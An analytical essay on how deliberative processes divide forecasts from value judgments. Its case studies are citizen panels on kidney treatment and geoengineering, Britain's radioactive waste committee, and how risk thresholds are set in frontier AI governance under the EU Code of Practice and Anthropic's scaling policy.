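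In practice, the scores don't cleanly separate forecasts from value judgments. A score for efficacy or cost rests mainly on a forecast, but a score for ethics is a value judgment. The scores also aren't proper forecasts, because a 60 for efficacy, for example, has no unit or date.

### Whom the kidney panels believed

*Challenging the 'view from nowhere'* (Davies and Burgess, 2004) describes the first use of the method, in London in 2002. The researchers divided thirty-four Camden residents into four panels by sex and social class. The panels appraised options that included better prevention, an opt-out system for organ donation, stem cell research and transplants from animals. Seventeen specialists appraised the same options in interviews.

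Each panel met six times. According to a 2004 user guide from the Deliberative Mapping project, members put preliminary scores on posters at the fourth meeting, then met the specialists at a one-day workshop. At the fifth meeting they revised their scores and divided 100 points among the criteria. Davies and Burgess report that the workshop had a critical impact on many of the scores, but there was no comparison group.

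Twelve specialists came to the workshop, and the citizens had to decide whom to believe about subjects they couldn't investigate themselves. Davies and Burgess found that the citizens considered whether a specialist's knowledge was connected to patients and whether the specialist was open to other kinds of expertise. The women's panels gave more weight to the connection to patients, and the men's panels gave more weight to openness.

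The medical profession's representatives did best on both. The citizens accepted that the two specialists from companies developing new technologies were sincere and knew their own field, but many thought them too absorbed in research to see what patients needed. The director of an institute of complementary medicine persuaded the fewest people. Many found him likeable, but some of the men disliked how he dismissed conventional medicine. A pleasant manner wasn't enough to persuade the citizens, which is a little more reassuring than what Blok saw at the Danish conference on environmental economics.

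The doctors seemed cautious about animal organs and stem cells, and many citizens came to agree that these technologies were too far off to help. That was a good forecast for animal organs, at least, since surgeons did not transplant a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient until March 2024, almost 22 years after the workshop. The citizens were also sensible to discount the optimism of people with a product to sell.

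Still, doctors who work with patients learn more about what a hospital can deliver than about how fast laboratory research will move, and the citizens might have believed the doctors even if the doctors had been wrong. A panel on AI that used the same two tests would probably trust a head teacher over an engineer at an AI company. That makes sense for forecasts about classrooms but could make forecasts of capabilities worse, since experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks less than superforecasters did.

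### Thirteen citizens and twelve specialists

*Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014) reports the citizens' half of the Norfolk study. The researchers recruited participants through an online survey that didn't reveal the topic. They excluded people with environmental expertise and chose a mix of ages, occupations and opinions. Seven men and six women took part, with the sexes in separate groups.

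The citizens had much less time than the kidney panels. They spent one day discussing climate change and developing criteria. On a second day several weeks later, they spent the first half questioning specialists and the second half scoring and weighting the options. They had booklets and a website to study between the two days, but said afterwards that they would have liked more time and information.

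The 12 specialists came from universities, charities, industry and government. A researcher took each of them through the four steps in an individual interview of one to three hours (Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues, 2013, *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal*). The specialists gave every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score. They could also rule out an option on principle, however well it did otherwise, which the citizens did not do.

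Everyone appraised seven options. Three were ways to cut emissions: encouraging people and firms to use less energy voluntarily, building more offshore wind farms, and expanding the trade in carbon permits. Three were forms of geoengineering. Biochar is charcoal made from plant matter and mixed into soil. Air capture uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air and then stores it. Stratospheric aerosol injection would spread particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The seventh option was to carry on as usual.

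### Did the citizens think of anything new?

The citizens produced 32 criteria and the specialists 61. The citizens had to negotiate a common list, while each specialist made a separate one and could repeat what others had said, so the totals don't show that the specialists had twice as many ideas.

The citizens' and specialists' lists of criteria were more alike than their group names suggest. Only the citizens had a separate group for safety, but the specialists raised leaks of stored carbon dioxide under the environment. The specialists had a group for political criteria, while the citizens discussed political acceptability under feasibility. The specialists also had a group for co-benefits, such as better soil from biochar, which the citizens lacked and which came from a single specialist.

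Bellamy (2013), *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the paper on the specialists, names some narrower criteria that only the citizens used. These included how long an option's effects would last and whether its damage could be undone. But when the specialists explained their scores for aerosol injection, they also mentioned irreversible damage and the sudden warming that would follow if the injections stopped. So a criterion that only the citizens used is not necessarily a risk that the specialists missed, and the same caution applies to lay lists of AI harms.

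The specialists were also more specific than the citizens, who worried that aerosols would alter weather patterns. The specialists named damage to the ozone layer, less rain in sub-Saharan Africa and changes to the Indian monsoon, and pointed out that the oceans would keep getting more acidic. A forecaster could turn each of these into a question with a number and a date.

### Similar rankings, different expectations

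Bellamy and colleagues emphasise that citizens and specialists ranked the options similarly overall. Both groups ranked voluntary energy saving and offshore wind highest, and aerosol injection and business as usual lowest. The main exception was the specialists from industry, who ranked air capture first.

Efficacy is the criterion closest to a forecast, and there the two sides often disagreed:

| Option | Citizens' rating of efficacy | Specialists' rating of efficacy |
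|---|---|---|
| Voluntary energy saving | Very high | Very poor |
| Offshore wind | High or very high | Moderate |
| Carbon trading | Poor | Poor |
| Biochar | Moderate | Poor |
| Air capture | Moderate | Moderate |
| Aerosol injection | High | Poor |
| Business as usual | Very poor | Very poor |

(The 2014 article has the two sides agreeing about voluntary energy saving on everything except politics. Both the paper on the specialists and Bellamy's thesis contradict this, and the thesis remarks on the contrast.)

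The dispute over voluntary energy saving was a disagreement about the future. Both sides thought many people might not bother to change their habits. The specialists considered this a decisive weakness, because each person gains little from saving energy when others don't, and people like their present way of life. The citizens marked the option down much less for it.

The dispute over aerosol injection was partly about what "efficacy" means. Four specialists judged it by how fast or how far the injections would cool the planet and gave very high scores. One of them called it "alarmingly easy". Three others gave very poor scores because the injections wouldn't reduce greenhouse gases. All seven could have accepted the same forecast of next century's temperatures. The citizens mostly had cooling in mind, and few doubted that the injections would work, though some worried that they would have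 to continue indefinitely.

Combining the scores hides such differences. Suppose one person gives an option 80 for efficacy and 20 for safety, and another gives it 20 and 80. With equal weights, both totals are 50, even though the first person expects the option to be effective but risky and the second expects the reverse.

The sum also explains how the specialists could rank voluntary energy saving near the top while doubting that it would achieve much, since an option that has little effect also does little damage. With four equally weighted criteria, an option that scores 10 for efficacy and 90 each for safety, cost and fairness totals 70, while one that scores 70 for efficacy and 50 for each of the others totals 55. This is the wrong way to combine the scores for someone who needs the problem solved, because a harmless option is worth little if hardly anybody takes it up.

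### What the specialists' weights reveal

The specialists made value judgments as well as forecasts. According to Bellamy's thesis, specialists from government gave the most weight on average to efficacy, and those from industry gave the most to feasibility. One industry specialist put 43% of the total weight on feasibility. Those from charities and campaign groups gave more weight to social issues than the other specialists did. Two specialists weighted all their criteria equally or almost equally, because they hesitated to rank them under so much uncertainty. A volcanologist's training doesn't make them better than a shop assistant at choosing these weights, which is a good argument for letting citizens set them.

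Four of the 12 specialists ruled out aerosol injection on principle, and five ruled out business as usual. Such a veto works like an unlimited weight, because no score on another criterion can make up for it. The specialists disagreed about whether to use vetoes at all. One, a government adviser, said that the world was in no position to rule anything out.

### The two specialists whom the citizens met

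Only two of the 12 specialists, a volcanologist and the manager of an international conservation charity, came to the workshop. A researcher outlined the views of the other ten.

The two specialists who attended were not typical in their views on aerosol injection, the most controversial option. Both had spoken in favour of geoengineering research in their first interviews, while two of the absent specialists had only argued against it. None of the four specialists who ruled out that option attended. The volcanologist had called aerosol injection "alarmingly easy", which may partly explain why the citizens rated its efficacy so highly.

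The specialists also disagreed about whether aerosols would be worse for the environment than carrying on as usual. The volcanologist thought geoengineering would always be better, another specialist thought the risks were about the same, and a third thought aerosols would add to the risks. The volcanologist was the only one of the three the citizens could question.

After the workshop, some citizens became cautiously more supportive of geoengineering. Bellamy and colleagues say that the two specialists had not promoted it, and that hearing about actual research made it seem less like fantasy. That is plausible, and the citizens still ranked aerosol injection near the bottom, so they did not fully adopt the volcanologist's view. But they had not scored the options before the workshop, so nobody can measure how far their views moved, or say whether two specialists opposed to geoengineering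 would have moved them the other way.

The choice of visitors may have mattered for carbon trading too. The women's group ranked it much lower than the men's did, and Bellamy and colleagues think the women probably misunderstood it. Their discussion had turned to possible wars over carbon credits. Neither visitor specialised in carbon markets, and the citizens scored the options that same day, so there was little chance to correct any misunderstanding. The women also tried to reach consensus, which brought their scores closer together, and an outsider could have mistaken that narrow spread for confidence.

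### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

Bellamy and colleagues conclude that citizens can reach informed judgments that are "fully comparable with those of specialists". The judgments are comparable in form, because both groups filled in the same kind of table. The study couldn't test whether they are equally accurate, since nobody has used aerosol injection on a scale that would show who was right.

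Two groups can also agree because they share an error. The same researchers chose and described the options for both groups, and the descriptions were somewhat uneven. They defined offshore wind as building more turbines, but aerosol injection as research and development. Most of the objections to aerosol injection concerned its use, such as altered weather and people's lack of consent. Someone could oppose using aerosols but support funding the research, and couldn't express both views in a single score.

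Overlapping criteria are another problem. Suppose a participant fears that aerosols will weaken the monsoon and therefore gives them lower scores for environment, safety, society and ethics. If each criterion has a weight of 0.15, one uncertain forecast affects scores that carry 60% of the total weight. If that forecast is wrong, most of the case against aerosols is wrong too.

Bellamy and colleagues could reply that earlier expert studies made the opposite mistake. Those studies often favoured aerosol injection, judging it mainly on cost, feasibility and cooling power. Adding consent and fairness to the criteria is reasonable, and many people would say these matter more than cost, but that defends the ranking's values rather than its forecasts.

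The samples were also tiny. One woman was ill on the day of the scoring, which left five people in her group. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 25 points, the average of five scores will typically be about 11 points away from that of a very large group. The researchers did not intend either sample to be statistically representative, and described the study as an exploratory map.

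A few of the expectations behind the scores can be compared with later events. The citizens thought offshore wind was affordable but expected long-term maintenance to raise its cost. The specialists also worried about costs, but expected larger projects and better technology to lower them. Offshore wind developers accepted about £115 to £120 per megawatt-hour in Britain's 2015 subsidy auction and about £37 in 2022, after adjusting for inflation. Prices have risen since then, but not to the 2015 level. The specialists were clearly closer on new wind farms, though the citizens may have been thinking of repairs to old ones.

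The specialists' doubts about voluntary energy saving have held up too. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2012. That is only a rough check, because emissions also depend on population, economic growth and government policy.

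## The British committee on radioactive waste, 2003 to 2006

In the Norfolk study, the same people scored the options and weighted the criteria. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which advised the government, tried that method in 2004 and then decided to divide the work. Specialists scored the options, and the committee set the weights itself after asking the public which criteria mattered most.

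### Thirty years of failed plans

CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) estimates that Britain had, or was bound to produce, about 478,000 cubic metres of the more dangerous waste, five times the volume of the Royal Albert Hall. The spent reactor fuel in this total takes around 300,000 years to become no more radioactive than the uranium ore it came from.

Every British plan for radioactive waste had met opposition. Local protests ended a drilling programme to find suitable rock. Trade unions, Greenpeace and foreign protesters stopped the dumping of waste at sea. Councils and residents in eastern England defeated proposals to bury waste there. In 1997, after a long public inquiry, the government refused permission for an underground laboratory at Sellafield in Cumbria, which left Britain without a plan.

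The government appointed the committee in November 2003 and asked it to find a solution that would protect people and "inspire public confidence". Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, describe an unusually mixed membership that included nuclear industry veterans, opponents of British nuclear policy, a lawyer and a lay member. Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), in *Nuclear risk management on stage*, divide the committee's work into framing, shortlisting, assessing options and integration. All three had worked on its scoring and weighting, so their account is well informed but not independent.

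| Step | Who decided | Who else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The committee | Consultants, peer reviewers, the public |
| Criteria | The committee | The public, interest groups, specialists |
| Scores | 69 specialists | Several hundred people and organisations, who commented |
| Weights | The committee | Citizens' panels, schools, discussion groups, interest groups |
| Recommendation | The committee | The public and interest groups, who commented on a draft |

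### From 15 options to a shortlist

The committee began with 15 options, including firing the waste into space and burying it in ice sheets. It dropped four that were only treatments, such as melting, and split storage into "interim" and "forever". It then applied pass-or-fail tests to the resulting 12 options, and eight failed. Members were unanimous on seven of these, but two dissented on the eighth, burial beneath the seabed. One of the tests, added through consultation, ruled out sending waste abroad if Britain could deal with it at home.

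Some of the tests were factual, such as whether anyone had shown that the method could work, and others were value judgments. For example, the committee rejected permanent storage partly because it would place an "unacceptable burden" on future generations. This worked like the vetoes some Norfolk specialists used, and it meant the committee had settled an important value question before anyone had weighted a criterion.

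The committee's evidence was thin at this stage. It commissioned 31 short studies, and many peer reviewers pointed out significant omissions. Its independent evaluator found the studies basic but adequate for their purpose, which seems fair for ruling out disposal in ice sheets.

The main surviving options were interim storage for up to 300 years, geological disposal and phased geological disposal. Geological disposal means burying the waste 200 to 1,000 metres down with no intention of retrieving it. In the phased version, the repository stays open for up to 300 years after it is filled. A fourth option, shallow burial, applied only to waste from dismantled reactors.

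### What the specialists scored

The committee settled on 27 detailed criteria in 11 groups. They included how well an option would protect the public from radiation in the first 300 years, how well it would withstand a terrorist attack, and how much cost it would leave to later generations. In seven workshops on subjects such as safety and security, the specialists first designed a scale from 1 to 9 for each criterion. In December 2005 they scored the options, discussing each score in front of about ten colleagues and trying to reach consensus.

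Most of these scores rested on forecasts, but they didn't include probabilities. Dietz and Morton think the committee would have handled uncertainty better with an explicitly probabilistic approach, like that of the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. An average score can hide a small chance of a terrible accident, because even the worst outcome is only eight points below the best. For example, a repository with a 99% chance of deserving a 9 for safety and a 1% chance of deserving a 1 would average 8.92, almost the same as one certain to deserve a 9.

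Some of the scores also depended on values or definitions, so people could agree about what would happen and still give different scores, as with the "efficacy" of aerosols in the Norfolk study. The specialists gave disposal high marks for reducing the burden on future generations, because nobody would have to guard or repackage buried waste. At least one committee member objected that a leaking repository would be a burden too. Some specialists also judged phased disposal to be more flexible than storage, since people could close an open repository fairly simply, whereas stored waste would still need a permanent solution. But most of the committee doubted that anyone would ever take the waste out again.

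### Who set the weights

CoRWM states explicitly that its members made the final judgment, at an open meeting in Brighton in March 2006, with the public's answers in front of them. Summarising the procedure as "experts scored and the public weighted" would therefore leave out the members' role. Dietz and Morton come close to this summary when they write that the public and interest groups supplied weights, but they add that members also deliberated over the weights.

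They used a method called swing weighting, which weights each criterion by how big the difference is between the top and bottom of its scale and how much that difference matters. Someone buying a car may care a lot about price, but if all the cars cost about the same, price should hardly affect the choice.

Four citizens' panels, each with 12 to 16 members of mixed age, sex and social class, met three times. The panels had asked to question specialists before assessing anything, and each spent most of a day doing so. For each of the 11 groups of criteria, they then judged how much the gap between the best and worst options mattered. Another 568 groups, including community groups and school classes, worked through a discussion guide and picked the four most important criteria and the two least important. In Bedfordshire, 1,305 students from 15 schools took part in a ranking exercise. National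 organisations and people from around nuclear sites weighted the 27 detailed criteria.

The groups that used the guide put the environment first, while the committee gave it only 7.1% of the weight. The groups had been asked what was important in general, whereas the committee was weighing how much the options differed, so the low weight does not mean the committee dismissed the groups' view.

The guide groups and the students also cared less than the citizens' panels about flexibility and the burden on future generations. The committee suggests this was because they had less opportunity to deliberate on these issues. That may be right, but they were also different people answering a differently worded question, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberation.

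### Did the ranking survive other weights?

For high-level waste, the intensely radioactive residue from reprocessing fuel, phased disposal ranked first, with ordinary geological disposal close behind. All forms of disposal ranked above all forms of storage.

The committee then tried to break this result. Halving the weight on the burden criterion did not put storage ahead, and neither did combining the highest cost estimates for disposal with the lowest for storage. The hardest test imitated the views of environmental campaigners:

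| Group of criteria | Committee's weight (%) | Weight in the campaigners' case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity (noise, traffic, views) | 1.7 | 10.7 |
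| Social and economic effects | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In this test the committee also lowered disposal's scores for burden and phased disposal's score for flexibility. Ordinary geological disposal still came first, narrowly ahead of underground stores near the existing waste. Phased disposal fell below some of the storage options. Separately, the committee found that storage would overtake geological disposal only if flexibility received about 35% of the total weight.

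The ranking was less stable for uranium, which is less hazardous and could be reused as fuel. Small changes in the weights given to burden and flexibility would have favoured a central underground store for it.

So for most of the waste, people with quite different values could have accepted the same ranking, provided they accepted the scores. The scores matter even to someone who cares only about flexibility. That person should prefer phased disposal if it really is more flexible than storage, but should choose storage if nobody will ever reopen the vaults. A survey of the public's values could not settle which of these is true.

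The table also has no row for safety after 300 years. The committee had assumed that storage would last at most 300 years and wanted to compare storage and disposal over the same period, so it left later harm to the public out of the calculation, along with cost. For spent fuel, the calculation covered about 0.1% of the time the fuel takes to become as harmless as uranium ore.

### The second judgment

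This gap was one reason the committee carried out what it called a "holistic" assessment, in which members compared whole options without adding up scores. Another reason was that members wanted to argue about burden and flexibility, which had been treated as settled in the scoring. The idea came from the Cooperative Discourse method of the sociologist Ortwin Renn, who helped design the process. Many people consulted in 2005 had also asked for a second method.

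Over several months, members discussed long-term safety, ethics, how long stores and containers would last, and whether institutions would survive to look after them. In April 2006, two weeks after setting the weights, they met in Edinburgh, marked the options they preferred for each kind of waste and debated the differences.

The hardest factual question was whether a repository would keep its contents away from people for hundreds of thousands of years. Supporters pointed out that deep rock in parts of Britain had been stable for many millions of years. They also cited Oklo in Gabon, where a natural nuclear reaction took place in a uranium deposit about two billion years ago and its products have since moved only a few tens of metres. In a worst-case calculation, the people most exposed 200,000 years from now would receive about five times Britain's average natural background radiation,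 though the most likely dose was negligible.

Sceptics replied that containers might corrode quickly, that gas might build up and that nobody could verify such a model. One member thought even the official worst case too risky and also took seriously the Low Level Radiation Campaign, a pressure group that considered radiation much more harmful than official estimates implied. Most members were unconvinced, partly because the campaign had not published the basis for its highest figures.

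Nobody will ever score these forecasts. But storing the waste instead also required a forecast, that governments would guard and rebuild the stores for centuries. Most members found that harder to believe, and chose disposal for that reason. A large majority preferred some form of disposal for the most dangerous waste.

The committee noted that this agreed with the calculation. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because its members had set the weights themselves and had already seen the ranking. The disagreements are more informative. Members sometimes seemed to give flexibility far more importance than its 16% weight implied, and some wanted to put plutonium in deep boreholes, which the calculation had ranked well below the other forms of disposal.

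The committee evidently did not trust its procedure for separating facts from values to make the decision, and said that such models are not meant to give the "right" answer. That was sensible, since a weighted sum can't show that the most important criterion is missing. But it meant that the separation ended at the last step, when a committee that was deliberately not a scientific one judged the central factual dispute and the values together. Because the scores and weights were public, outsiders could at least see where the committee's final judgment departed from them, which readers of the Danish reports could not.

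### One set of votes, two majorities

Members also disagreed about how to add up the citizens' preferences. One member combined the votes for storage and phased disposal, because both would keep the waste retrievable. This gave majorities of 61% in the citizens' panels, 61% in the guide groups and 58% in the schools. Several others combined all the forms of disposal and got 60%, 63% and 97% in the same groups.

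Both sides were counting the supporters of phased disposal. Since the two totals for the panels add up to 121%, at least 21% of the votes must have been in both. The overlap is at least 24% for the guide groups and 55% for the schools. The committee needed to know why these people liked phased disposal, but the votes didn't include reasons. It consulted the public again in May, and the citizens appeared to confirm that they wanted some form of disposal.

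The members unanimously preferred to close the repository early, but couldn't agree on whether to recommend this when so many citizens favoured keeping it open. The committee left the question for further debate.

On 31 July 2006 the committee recommended geological disposal, with secure interim storage until a repository was ready and in case the plan failed. It also recommended more research and said that only willing communities should host a repository, with a right to withdraw up to an agreed point. Every member endorsed the package, although one had recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated long-term safety.

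### The disputes over science and specialists

A House of Lords committee criticised CoRWM's early work in December 2004. CoRWM concedes that it had concentrated on public engagement and had not fully explained how it would use science. The Royal Society's *The long-term management of radioactive waste* urged CoRWM to engage more effectively with scientists and called for any successor to have much stronger scientific capacity. Shortly before the final report, the Royal Society's *CoRWM* (2006) welcomed geological disposal but hoped for a more detailed scientific rationale.

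The committee replied that most of the scientific work had always belonged in the later stages, when the specialists did their scoring. The Lords later found the committee's emphasis on science encouraging. A group of senior outside scientists and engineers met to review the work and judged it fit for purpose, but the committee published only a short summary of the meeting, so readers can't examine the group's reasons.

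The choice of specialists is a more serious problem, because the procedure relies on their scores. The committee chose them with advice from independent academics and from a panel set up by the environment department's chief scientific adviser. It invited the nuclear industry and environmental groups, but few scientists from the environmental groups took part, especially in the safety workshop. The committee admits that this may have increased agreement on the scores.

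The committee replied that these groups had few experts to spare, that some independent specialists who had worked for them did take part, and that anyone could comment on the scores. The campaigners' case also included a test of some lower scores for disposal, but the committee's account of that test mentions changes only to burden and flexibility. Disposal won so narrowly that a somewhat lower safety score might have reversed the result, and safety was the subject on which the critics were missing.

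A related complaint was that much of the expertise on disposal belonged to organisations that favoured nuclear power. The committee responded by consulting the learned societies, whose members included many independent scientists. Greenpeace and several other environmental groups still opposed geological disposal.

### What happened to the recommendation

Morton and colleagues call the committee's recommendations "remarkably well-received". IEMA (2006), the professional body for environmental managers, reports that ministers accepted geological disposal and the need for interim storage in October 2006. The UK Government responded to all 15 recommendations and drew up terms for a reconstituted committee to advise it. But a new Scottish government rejected deep disposal in 2007 and later chose near-surface facilities.

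Finding a site has been much harder. In 2013 Cumbria's county council voted to leave the search, although two of the area's borough councils wanted to continue. The government then began a new search, from which Lincolnshire's county council later withdrew. *Special investigation* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that by August 2026 communities had opposed a site in three areas, and only Mid Copeland and South Copeland, both in Cumbria, remained. *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026) reports that environmental groups had left the South Copeland partnership in July.

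These withdrawals show that public support for burying waste somewhere poorly predicts whether people will accept it nearby. The citizens' panels had represented the country, and no member had to decide about a repository in their own town. The withdrawals don't show that the committee chose the wrong option, because it had recommended that communities be free to leave.

The timetable has also slipped. Responding to the committee's report, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (2006) pointed out that burial could not begin before 2045 on the committee's timeline, and argued that the waste problem remained unsolved. *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) gives an expected start in the 2050s and a cost of £20 billion to £53 billion in 2017–18 prices. The government has still not chosen a site, and any site it proposes will have to pass a test of local public support.

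## Dividing forecasts from value judgments in frontier AI decisions

The British committee took almost three years to reach its recommendation, but AI companies decide much faster. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presents the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. According to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security around its weights, the numbers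 a thief would need to copy it.

A day later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The figure is small partly because Anthropic stopped only the pretraining run and continued its other research. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial". Both descriptions can be right, because he was thinking of Anthropic's place in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

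The decision breaks down into these questions:

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How long does the delay postpone dangerous capabilities? | Forecasters |
| How much do six weeks of work reduce the chance that someone steals the model? | Forecasters, with help from security specialists |
| How bad would a catastrophe be, compared with getting AI's benefits a few days later? | A citizen panel |
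| How much risk may a company impose on people who never agreed to it? | A citizen panel |
| Should Anthropic start training in January? | Nobody, without answers to the other four |

It is tempting to read "2 to 3 days" as proof that the delay was pointless. But a delay that barely postpones the dangers probably barely postpones the benefits either. Suppose it costs society three days of AI's benefits, and a panel judges a catastrophe to be 50 times as bad as losing a full year of them, which is 18,250 days' worth. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 3 in 18,250, or about 1 in 6,000. Whether six weeks of security work does that is a forecast, and the 2 to 3 days don't answer it. (Anthropic also loses revenue, but its competitors would gain some of that, so a panel might reasonably ignore it.)

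Lifland also forecasts the effects of a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, but citizens could still use them, for instance to discuss whether five more months to prepare for mass automation would justify waiting five months longer for new medicines.

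The larger disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is harder to delegate to citizens. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible because he thinks making the risks very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. Much of this disagreement is about facts, so a panel that voted for one of them would be guessing at the answer to a technical question.

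### Who sets the acceptable level in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

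The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses forecasts in two main places. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, may draw on surveys and combined forecasts, and must explain its assumptions. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may give these estimates as a percentage range or just a single word such as "moderate".

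The company makes the value judgment when it sets its "acceptance criteria". It defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, how accurate similar past assessments were. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

So the company sets the level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company has to fix its criteria in advance, so it can't relax them when a release date approaches. But nothing guarantees that the criteria were strict to begin with. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Under the Code, the company's own staff make that decision.

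Citizens appear in the Code mainly as a source of information. Lay interviews, surveys and community consultations are the last item on a list of research methods that begins with web searches, and a company can skip them. Their stated purpose is to investigate how models affect people. The company must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to proceed, but it may report that they have none.

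The rest of the European system also gives ordinary people little role. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), which a company allocates itself. The AI Act has an Advisory Forum, but it is a forum of organised interests, which is quite different from a panel drawn by lot. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, its members elected two co-chairs in November, one from a digital rights organisation and one from an AI analytics company.

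### Who sets it at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the kind of company framework that the Code requires. It defines thresholds by capability, such as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Every three to six months, the company's specialists write a risk report, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision.

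Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outside reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities. They can publicly disagree with the company's reasoning, but they have no veto. The public can read a redacted version of the report but has no part in approving it.

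In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to do the latter alone. It argues that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace. That argument combines a forecast about competitors with a value judgment, which citizens are well placed to make, about whether a company may impose a risk because someone else would otherwise impose a larger one.

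One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on a forecast. The company treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation could plausibly account for much of the difference. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a securities filing of 10 November. It based the decision on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

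Acting on a forecast makes sense here, since waiting for proof would mean acting too late. But the filing doesn't state how much acceleration the company expects, or when. METR, which reviewed the unredacted evidence, says it could not make forecasts for future models public. Citizens who wanted to set their own threshold would therefore have no company forecast to compare it with.

### From benefits and harms to a threshold

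A panel could set a threshold with the weather forecasters' rule. If B is the benefit of releasing a model and H is the harm it might cause, the company should release it only when the probability of harm is below B/H. A panel that considers the harm 50 times as large as the benefit should accept a probability of up to 1/50, or 2%. If some members say 20 times and others say 200, their thresholds are 5% and 0.5%.

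The members can choose between 20 and 200 without knowing anything about AI models, but they need to know what they are comparing. Two mistakes are easy to make here.

One mistake is to compare releasing the model with never releasing it. The company can usually wait, so B should be what society loses by waiting. Suppose a three-month delay would lose a twentieth of the model's benefits and remove all the risk. The threshold for releasing it immediately then falls from 2% to 0.1%. If the delay would remove only half of the risk, the threshold is 0.2%. Forecasters should estimate how much risk the delay would remove.

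The other mistake is to forget that companies keep releasing models. A panel that accepts a 2% risk of catastrophe for each of ten models has accepted an overall risk of about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), if the risks are independent. Most people who agree to 2% would probably be surprised by 18%. It would be safer for a panel to limit the total risk for a year and let the regulator divide it among releases.

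### How much risk people would accept

Few surveys from 2025 and 2026, if any, have asked people for the highest probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Most ask how worried people are or how fast AI should develop. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute published a survey in which 64% of American adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Taken literally, "proven safe" implies a threshold close to zero. The respondents probably didn't have a number in mind, though, and the institute campaigns for restrictions on AI. The American participants in *Particip-AI*, by contrast, cared more about losing the benefits of AI than about misuse, but they were judging uses they had picked themselves.

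People who agree on every fact about AI can still accept very different levels of risk, depending on how much they value extra income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Someone who gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of income would run this AI for about 40 years, accepting a total extinction risk of about 33%. Someone who gets less satisfaction from each successive doubling would stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

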